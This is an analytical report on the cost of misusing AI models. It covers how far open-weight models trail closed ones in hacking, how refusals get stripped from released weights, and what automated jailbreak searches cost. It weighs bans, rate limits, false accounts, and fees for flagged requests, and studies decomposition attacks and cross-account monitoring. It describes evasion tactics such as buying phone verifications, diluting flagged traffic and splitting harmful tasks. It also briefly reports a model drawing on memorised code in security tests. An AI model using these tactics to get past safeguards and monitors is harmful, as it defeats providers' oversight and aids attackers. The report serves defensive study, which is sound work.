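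The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that a developer who releases a model's weights can't withdraw them later. The refusals trained into the model remain, but anyone with the weights can often reverse them easily. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that the altered copy could still do most of its normal tasks.

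The attacker needs hardware, or money to rent it, because the most capable open-weight models don't run on an ordinary laptop. But the running costs can be low. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for one run, whether or not the attack succeeded, and Opus got further for the money.

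An attacker who uses an open-weight model instead loses some quality, and several groups have tried to measure how much. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an estimate of about three months in October 2025.

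In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models from February. On the best-known simulated network, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI considers the short tasks better evidence because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

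Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch, October 2026) gives a newer estimate that covers GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that AISI tested.

| Published | Source | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
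| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the lag grew between July and October. All these estimates could also be too low. *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't train for, and finds that the public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that testers sometimes use third-party hosts that run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

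The lag also depends on the task. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Around the same time, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Claude Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working exploits. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April.

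Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August, between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a restricted model. When Anthropic tested both on the same set of Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, building complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts against 56 of 410.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to stress the danger of Z.ai's models, but the security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, running it through 13 simulated attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular also gave a reason for caution about such tests. In a separate exercise on finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training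 in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Memory can't explain all of the model's successes, because Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unreported flaws.

If an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, restricting the closed one no longer keeps that help from him. For hacking, the estimates suggest that a restriction delays attackers by roughly four to seven months, and perhaps less for a particular skill. AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, so they shouldn't be used to estimate how long a restriction would keep biological knowledge scarce.

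Even then, the substitute may be less reliable. Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model completed it in six or seven. An attacker with plenty of time can run the weaker model again, unless each failure risks alerting the target. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests didn't measure how much that risk would matter.

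Closed developers also have some control over the length of the lag. Distillation can help a company build a good model quickly, so providers that keep out distillers may delay the open-weight models that would otherwise undercut their restrictions, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model immediately gets its full capabilities. Like anyone who holds a model's weights, the thief can run it outside the provider's controls and train away its refusals. The developer can't recall the copy and may not know it exists.

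Rescorla treats the theft of model weights as an ordinary computer security problem. A provider serves its model from systems connected to the internet, and someone who breaks into those systems could copy the weights like any other confidential file. Identity checks on customers don't stop him, because he doesn't need an account.

How hard it is to steal a model's weights depends on the developer's security and on who is trying. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as those run by leading states. A developer that says it has reached a level is predicting how well its defences would work, and outsiders can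 rarely check this.

Few jailbreakers could steal the weights of a well-defended model, and fewer could afford the hardware to run it. The main threat of theft comes from states and the most capable criminal groups, who could keep the model to themselves and use it for years. If a thief published the weights, everyone else would get an open-weight model without the usual lag behind closed models.

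Distillation is much easier than stealing a model's weights, but it produces only an imitation, which may lack some of the original's abilities. The attacker needs only to send the model a great many queries, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. Rescorla compares the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot AI with the 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI was reportedly serving in 2025. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies, but he concludes that a provider probably can't exclude all such traffic.

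### Is it worth trying to prevent misuse?

Rescorla believes providers can't practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users. He thinks safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but he expects researchers to keep finding new jailbreaks and doubts that providers will make jailbreaking hard in the near future, if ever. Even if they did, a well-funded attacker could download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, or hire someone to do it. No one can recall a model after its release, so improvements in removing refusals also apply to models that seemed safe when they came out. At best, he writes, safeguards force such attackers to supply their own computers and accept results "slightly behind" those of the best closed models.

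He therefore wants governments to concentrate on what attackers do with a model's help. That means restricting the ingredients for chemical and biological weapons and watching for people who try to buy those ingredients. It also means protecting against hacking by finding and fixing flaws in the most important software, or by using AI to rewrite it in safer programming languages. These measures work regardless of which model the attacker used or how the attacker got it.

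His conclusion is about skilled and well-funded attackers, and he accepts that access controls can do more against others. He thinks strict rules on mainstream platforms would make non-consensual sexual images much harder to produce and could significantly reduce the number made and shared. Specialised sites and downloaded models would remain, but some people wouldn't bother to look for them.

It is less clear that this works for text models. Finding a copy without refusals takes little skill, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. Open-weight models are also doing more of the expert work. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, to combine two known flaws into an exploit, which took 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing. But those 20 minutes came from experts, and a beginner might not have known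 what to ask for or whether the result worked.

Delay is a better reason for restricting access. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for this purpose. The selected partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and are defending its decision, but Mozilla, an outside organisation, has reported that Mythos found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

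Rescorla doubts that defenders can usually find and fix flaws in existing software first, because attackers have similar tools. He excludes the Firefox example because Mozilla had early access to Mythos. But that exception supports restricting access, since for a few months Mozilla could search its own code with a tool that most attackers did not have.

A flaw stays open to attack until users install the fix. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits by studying Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so a defender who is slow to deliver updates can lose part of their head start over attackers.

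Open-weight models also help defenders, including those a closed developer would not have selected. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. A critic in the same article responds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Rescorla similarly notes that many critical systems lack money and staff for security. Four to seven months may be long enough for a browser company to find its worst flaws and ship fixes, but it is probably too short for a hospital to replace old equipment or for a government to organise the rewriting of widely used software.

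## How do rate limits, prices and bans change the cost of an attack?

Open-weight models limit how long a provider can restrict access to a capability. Until they catch up, an attacker who wants the best models must go through a provider that can limit each account's request rate, charge for every request and ban people whose requests trigger its classifiers. How much these controls hinder him depends mostly on whether he is looking for a jailbreak or already has one.

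### Finding a jailbreak and using one

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version of its classifiers. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, participants together worked for about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Within seven days, four of them got harmful answers to all eight test questions, but only one found a fully universal jailbreak.

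Someone who copies a finished jailbreak skips the work of developing it. They may need only one account and a few requests, and may trigger no flags if the jailbreak gets past the classifiers. The person who made thousands of failed attempts to develop it is much more likely to be banned than the people who use it later.

Others can copy a jailbreak only if its finder shares it, and a jailbreak that circulates widely is likely to reach the provider, which can then try to block it. A finder who wants to keep a jailbreak working therefore has a reason to keep it secret or sell it to only a few people.

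### What an automated search cost

In February 2026, AISI announced that it had automated the search for jailbreaks against two of the strongest defences in use. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Each query cost about 0.05 cents against Anthropic's classifiers and 0.026 cents against OpenAI's.

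Both searches produced universal jailbreaks. AISI tested them on questions about biological misuse not used in the searches, and graded the answers by whether they contained particular technical details. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the average score rose from zero to 25.5%, or to 68% when the testers also used basic techniques such as asking again. The average for GPT-5 was 75.6%. Someone using one of these jailbreaks might therefore need several tries to get a full answer, but those tries would take a tiny fraction of the effort that went into finding the jailbreak.

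The bills of $330 and $210 exclude labour, which makes up most of the real cost. AISI spent months developing the attack. It has withheld some details, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the results even with AISI's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets, who would struggle to do the same. But most of this work only has to be done once. A group with a working system could run it again for a few hundred dollars, plus whatever it lost in bans.

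Both companies had exempted AISI's accounts from bans. The searches triggered many flags, and AISI expects that the companies would probably have banned ordinary accounts. Its results show that an attacker with exempt accounts could beat the classifiers, but not how much time and money the same search would take without the exemption.

AISI tested the defences as they stood in November 2025, and told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing. Both reproduced the attack and developed measures against it. In its announcement, AISI doesn't describe those measures or say how much they raise the cost of the attack. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which analyses many requests together, because better classifiers alone may not be enough.

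OpenAI publicly describes some checks that are based on more than a single request. According to one of its help pages, recent account activity can affect whether a user faces extra biology and cybersecurity checks, and some users see a message that their conversations have collected "multiple flags". The page doesn't link these checks to AISI's attack.

### How many accounts would a stranger need?

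A rough calculation shows how much difference bans could make. Its figures of 660,000 queries and $330 come from AISI's test, and the other values are assumptions.

If each account can send 60 queries a minute, one account would need 7.6 days to send 660,000 queries, and ten would need about 18 hours. Without bans, the attacker can save about a week by opening nine more accounts.

Now suppose that the classifiers flag half of the queries and the provider bans an account after 10 flags. Each account lasts about 20 queries, or 20 seconds at full speed. The whole search sets off 330,000 flags and uses up 33,000 accounts. If a false account costs $1, the accounts cost $33,000, 100 times as much as the queries.

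Under other assumptions, the accounts cost *N* × *f* × *p* ÷ *b*, where *N* is the number of queries, *f* the share that the classifiers flag, *p* the price of an account and *b* the number of flags that leads to a ban. In the table, *N* stays at 660,000 and *f* at one half, while *p* and *b* vary.

| Flags before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
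| 1 | 330,000 | $33,000 | $330,000 | $1,650,000 |
| 10 | 33,000 | $3,300 | $33,000 | $165,000 |
| 100 | 3,300 | $330 | $3,300 | $16,500 |
| 1,000 | 330 | $33 | $330 | $1,650 |

The provider can get the same effect by making accounts ten times as expensive or by banning them after a tenth as many flags. Neither measure adds much to the attacker's bill if the provider is lenient. If accounts cost $1 and the provider bans them after 1,000 flags, bans only double the bill.

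All these figures assume that the attacker can easily replace each account. Opening 33,000 accounts that look unrelated is hard, and a provider that recognises that they belong to one customer could ban most of them before they send anything. The figures in the table are therefore close to the minimum for a provider that bans promptly.

Bans are a much smaller burden for an expert who works by hand. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, the team needs between about 30 minutes and about five hours per jailbreak. Participants in Anthropic's contest averaged roughly 80 exchanges an hour. At that pace, an expert would make 400 attempts in five hours. If the classifiers flagged half of them and the provider banned accounts after 10 flags, the expert would use up 20 accounts, which would cost $20 at the assumed price. Having to change accounts every 15 minutes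 might be a bigger nuisance than the expense.

But few people can do this, and most of them could earn more by reporting what they find. AISI's automated search matters because it could eventually let people without these skills find jailbreaks, and bans raise the cost of that kind of search the most.

### What a false account costs

The assumed price of $1 is in a realistic range for at least part of the cost. Many online services verify new users by sending a code to their phone number, and vendors sell numbers for this purpose. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of prices for these numbers. The study behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

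| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification, July 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also vary between platforms. A verification averaged $0.08 worldwide for Meta, Grindr or Shopify and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

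The list price understates the cost because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify false American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers had to pay for failures too, each successful American verification, at an average price of $0.26 per attempt, would cost about $1.24 at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one.

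The researchers' announcement doesn't give the price of an account with an AI provider. An account may also need a means of payment, especially to send requests through an API. OpenAI's *Rate limits* shows that a customer has to pay $5 to reach the first paid tier. This is trivial for a real business, which can spend the $5 on requests. An attacker who loses each account after 20 queries would have used less than one cent of it. If OpenAI had flagged half of the 800,000 queries AISI sent it and banned an account after every 10 flags, the search would have used up 40,000 accounts and $200,000 in first payments, compared with $210 for the queries themselves.

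That estimate is probably too high for some attackers. OpenAI has a free tier, so attackers need to pay the $5 only for models and volumes that the free tier doesn't cover. Those who use stolen cards or keys don't pay it themselves, but they need a new card or key after each ban.

Governments can also affect these prices. In April 2025 Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that the sellers use. Russia banned people from registering accounts on others' behalf, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers. But the University of Cambridge researchers found that sellers based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries. A provider that accepts numbers from any country gets little protection from one country's strict rules.

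### Slow bans

In the worked example, the provider bans an account at its tenth flag. Real enforcement can be much slower, and the delay may matter more than the number of flags.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. The document doesn't say how many high-risk requests count as "repeatedly".

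A customer sending 80 requests a minute can send 800,000 in a week, as many as AISI's search against GPT-5 needed. An attacker who ignored the warning might therefore finish before losing the account. But OpenAI may act sooner by holding back an answer while it runs further checks or, in serious cases, blocking an account. The seven days are therefore a guide to how it treats ordinary customers, and others may get less time. The errors it returns in the meantime could also slow a search.

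The table shows how many accounts a search of 660,000 queries would use up if the provider took some time to ban each one. It assumes that the attacker uses each account at full speed until the ban.

| Time until the ban takes effect | Accounts needed at 60 queries a minute | Accounts needed at 4,000 queries a minute |
|---|---|---|
| None (banned at the tenth flag) | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| One hour | 184 | 3 |
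| One day | 8 | 1 |
| Seven days | 2 | 1 |

With a one-hour delay between the alarm and the ban and a limit of 60 queries a minute, the accounts cost $184 at $1 each instead of $33,000. A provider whose staff review every case before banning anyone could therefore lose nearly all the protection that a strict threshold seems to offer. The table also shows the value of a rate limit, which restricts how much an attacker can do with an account between setting off the alarm and losing access.

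OpenAI acts faster on hacking. *Cybersecurity checks* allows it to suspend access temporarily once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and to review the activity during the suspension. The suspension appears to last up to seven days unless the customer appeals successfully. OpenAI says that it is still adjusting these systems and that they may sometimes flag legitimate security work. A temporary suspension does less harm to an innocent customer than a ban, so the provider can justify imposing it on weaker evidence.

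A provider can also restrict access to a model without closing the account. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes sending some requests from affected accounts to another model. Users can regain access by joining a programme for trusted customers. OpenAI planned to move in most cases from judging accounts to judging individual requests, which would help security researchers whose account history looks unusual. It could also help someone running a long search for a jailbreak, because OpenAI would assess each request without considering earlier ones. OpenAI could avoid that by still counting each account's flagged requests.

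### What published ban figures show

Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026, earlier edition of the same web page) and 690,000 for the six months before that (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the banned users were jailbreakers. The 2026 editions cover breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on supported regions, whereas the 2025 edition mentions only its usage policy. Some of the growth may come from this wider definition, and some from an increase in users. One person with a thousand false accounts can also receive a thousand bans.

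In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day on average. The 33,000 accounts in the worked example would be roughly half a day's bans. Spread over a month, they would add less than 2% to the month's total, so Anthropic would be unlikely to notice the search from the number of bans alone.

Few banned users get their accounts back. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, which is 3% of appeals and about 0.1% of bans. More than 0.1% of bans may have been mistakes, since many people who lose an account unfairly probably open another one or go to a competitor without appealing.

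### Rate limits

The limits that providers publish are far too high to stop a search like AISI's. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 of 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the customer's tier. At 4,000 a minute, 660,000 requests take two hours and 45 minutes, if they are short enough to stay within a separate limit on the amount of text. The lowest standard tier's spending cap of $500 a month is also more than the $330 that AISI spent.

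Anthropic may start new customers in an evaluation tier, with limits below the published ones. It raises these limits as the customer builds up a history, and says this is partly to prevent fraud and abuse. An Anthropic support page says that no deposit or purchase moves a customer up a tier. But at OpenAI, customers move up by spending more, and $1,000 is enough for the top tier.

Account history is harder to buy in bulk than phone numbers. An attacker who loses his accounts after 20 queries would never get beyond the evaluation tier and would have to do the whole search at its lower limits. He could try to age his accounts by sending harmless requests for a few weeks, but he would lose those weeks as well as the price of the account with each ban. The rule would not stop someone who steals an established customer's key.

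Both companies also restrict how quickly a customer's traffic can grow. Anthropic has a ramp limit, under which it can reject requests from an organisation whose usage jumps suddenly, even if that usage is still below the organisation's ordinary limit. OpenAI advises customers who send more than a million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. These rules mainly protect the servers. They would delay a search on one account by minutes or hours but hardly affect one spread over many accounts.

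A rate limit alone can't stop an attacker who has many accounts, because each account has its own allowance. If a provider allowed 75 queries an hour per account, 660,000 queries would take about a year on one account but less than four days on 100. The limit affects how long the attack takes or how many accounts it requires, but not the total number of queries.

A limit of 75 requests an hour would make the service useless to most businesses. A customer at Anthropic's highest standard limit for Opus 5.5 can send 660,000 requests in 51 minutes. Such a customer might be a company answering questions for hundreds of thousands of people, who would all share one allowance because Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits for the whole organisation.

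Competition among providers pushes rate limits up. OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit for its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute, according to *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, a thread on its developer forum. One developer in the thread complained that a single request could fail under a limit of 30,000. Anthropic's highest published tier allowed 2 million input tokens a minute when the programmer Simon Willison compared providers in September 2025. Its lowest standard tier now allows that much for Opus 5.5.

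### Large customers and false alarms

Big customers also make it harder to ban accounts after a fixed number of flags. Anthropic has reported that its newer classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000. If most of these refusals are mistakes, an honest customer sending 13,000 requests a minute would collect 10 flags in less than two minutes, after about 20,000 requests.

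A provider can avoid this by looking at the share of an account's requests that set off flags. In the worked example, the attacker's share is 50%, a thousand times the ordinary rate. He could lower it by adding harmless requests, but to bring 330,000 flags down to 0.1% of his traffic, he would have to send 330 million requests, which would cost about $165,000 at the price AISI paid. A network that already carries other people's traffic could hide the flagged requests more cheaply.

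Banning a whole organisation may also punish thousands of people for what one of them did. OpenAI lets companies attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for an individual user without revealing their name, so that OpenAI can block only that user. It recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity checks, though, a company that doesn't use them risks a temporary loss of access for all its users.

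The identifiers leave part of the work of keeping blocked users out to the company that built the app. OpenAI warns that a block is effective only if that company can stop the user from opening a new account. If the app requires only an email address, a banned user can return within minutes, and a false account costs almost nothing. But the company can lose its own access after repeated violations, so it can't ignore the problem indefinitely.

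### Charging for blocked requests

A provider could make failed attempts expensive without banning anyone. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, lists a $0.05 fee in its *Pricing* for each request to one of its APIs that its system judges to break the rules and blocks before the model generates an answer.

If Anthropic had charged the same fee in AISI's test and its classifiers had flagged half of the queries, the 330,000 flags would have cost $16,500, or 50 times the original bill. An honest customer who sent a million requests, with one in 2,000 flagged by mistake, would pay $25. The fee falls almost entirely on people whose queries are flagged very often, and unlike a fixed ban threshold, it doesn't cut off a large customer for a small share of false alarms.

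A fee for each flag also costs the attacker the same however many accounts he uses. But the provider can't collect it from someone using a stolen key. Customers might also object to paying for a classifier's mistakes, particularly security companies whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

### Sharing the cost of a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak can recover his costs by selling it. If he spent $33,000 on accounts and sold the jailbreak to 1,000 people, he would break even at $33 each. The buyers could use their own accounts normally, and the rate limit and ban threshold would add little to their costs.

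The provider can control how long the jailbreak remains useful. If it blocks the jailbreak after a month, the finder has to search again and pay for another 33,000 accounts, or find a cheaper way. AISI warns that its attack is a general method and that blocking one result can't fix it, so a group with a working system could keep producing new jailbreaks. At the assumed prices, a replacement every month would cost about $400,000 a year in accounts and queries. A state could easily afford that, and so could a criminal business with enough customers, but most individuals couldn't.

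## What can monitoring across requests and accounts detect?

A ban threshold applies to the flags on one account, so it does little against someone who spreads a search over thousands of accounts, and nothing against someone whose requests never trigger a flag. To catch either, a provider has to analyse many requests together. This batch-level monitoring can cover one long conversation, everything a customer has sent, or traffic from seemingly unrelated customers.

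### What single exchanges hide

A classifier that scores one exchange at a time can block a failed jailbreak, but it doesn't take earlier attempts into account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI company that tested more than 12,000 ways of getting Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. Most of them failed, and the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anyone who read the requests together would have recognised that the company was searching for a method that worked. The automated search in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* also produced many flags.

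Decomposition may leave no failures to count, because the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He reportedly asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. A hobby shooter might ask the same questions.

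In other cases the harm comes from what the customer does with ordinary answers. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps advertised as fully human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of any role-play app, and the fraud wasn't visible in any one exchange.

### How much decomposition helps an attacker

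An attacker gains nothing from a strong model if a weak one without safeguards can complete the same task. Brown and colleagues therefore define misuse uplift as *a* − *w*, where *a* is the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with the strong model's help and *w* is the share a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly.

Most existing tests couldn't measure this because weak models could already pass them. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from an older test to make them more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. This left fifty biology questions and some on hacking.

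In the decomposition attack, a small open-weight model split each biology question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to the strong model, and worked out an answer from the replies. The attacker could call the strong model up to 12 times per question. The table compares an improved version of this attack with four published jailbreaks.

| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct with decomposition |
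|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

The weak model did little better than guessing. If each question has four possible answers, guessing scores 25%, so GPT-5's 50.6% is an uplift of about 26 percentage points over guessing.

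Decomposition made the biggest difference with GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. It answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the parts. An attacker had less reason to split up questions for models that answered most of them directly. A provider that makes jailbreaking harder may therefore push some attackers towards decomposition, which gives refusals and classifiers less information to act on.

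The benchmark gives better evidence that decomposition gets past refusals than of how much it would help in a laboratory. It has only fifty questions and uses agreement among three models as a proxy for the correct answer. Picking the right option is also very different from making a weapon.

Brown and colleagues also tested how well a filter could recognise the parts of a harmful question. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the filter gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. An off-the-shelf filter had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of harmful questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these to 0.89 and 0.76.

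The next step was to judge users instead of prompts. A simple version passed each user's most recent prompts (fewer than 100) to a classifier. It worked when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but an attacker could send enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of the recent set. Brown and colleagues then kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's whole history, however old, and gave them to a model together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained filter.

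Adding harmless prompts still caused many more false alarms with every classifier tested. Hiding 12 questions among 1,200 requests would cost only about 60 cents at the price AISI paid per query, although diluting the flags from an automated search could cost more than $100,000. The detection method also assumes that the provider can trace all of an attacker's prompts to one user.

### How batch-level monitoring works

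The provider first has to decide what data to keep. The text of prompts and answers is the most informative, and each request's classifier score is useful even when it was too low to block the request. Account records add the time of each request, the network address, the email address and the payment method.

The provider then groups the requests, most simply by account. Shared payment methods or network addresses can link seemingly unrelated accounts. Anthropic connected one new account to a banned account farm because both had used the same proxies. The provider can also group requests by similarity, whoever sent them. To do this, it converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the groups are too narrow, an attack is split across several of them, and if they are too broad, unrelated customers appear to be working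 together.

Next, the provider adds up the evidence in each group. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while requests arrive. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system compares the request's embedding with the average embedding of each existing group, and starts a new group if none is close enough. Each group stores its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. If a group's highest scores add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

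Suppose the ordinary monitor blocks a request at a score of 0.8, and the language model reviews a group of related requests when their combined score reaches 2. Four related requests from four accounts score 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. None is blocked, but together they score 2.2, so the language model reviews them. Comparing each request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request, and about 99% of traffic passed with almost no extra delay.

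Refusing the latest request stops only that request. Staff can also review the whole group of related requests. They can then warn, suspend or ban the customers behind them, or retrain the classifiers on the findings. Providers report some cases outside the company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for tips about child sexual abuse material. Most came from matching uploads against known images, which doesn't require batch-level monitoring. After investigating a hacking campaign, Anthropic tells the authorities and the victims.

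### Detection rates in 2026

Brown and colleagues tested their system with an attack that spread hacking exercises across separate accounts. A weaker open-weight model planned the work and sent small tasks to GPT-5.2, which never received the full objective. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% this way, although some of the gain may have come from the software that organised the work. Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

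| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

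Monitoring across accounts detected about 11 percentage points more campaigns at the same false-alarm rate, or halved the false alarms at the same detection rate. A campaign counted as detected if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so an attacker may have received several answers before the refusal. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

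The system also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Over two months, six testers made more than 100,000 attack attempts under 1,159 user names. They kept reusing variants of the same jailbreaks, even when they changed names. As related activity built up across sessions, the system flagged more of their requests. Adding text to a single long conversation didn't have the same effect. Six people probably repeat themselves more than a large population of attackers would, but anyone running an automated search also produces many variants of one text.

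Some monitors do much worse. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one that rechecks a conversation after every turn, using role-play attacks in which each message is polite. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged 12% of those and 15% of the rest, which is slightly worse than flagging conversations at random.

Attackers are even harder to stop when the provider can't link their identities. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against such attackers, and each one either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

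### Honest users who act together

Grouping accounts by similarity also links honest users. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives the examples of hundreds of students with the same homework deadline and a company whose scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. The paper is about copying a model by collecting its answers, but the same problem arises in detecting a jailbreaker who uses many accounts.

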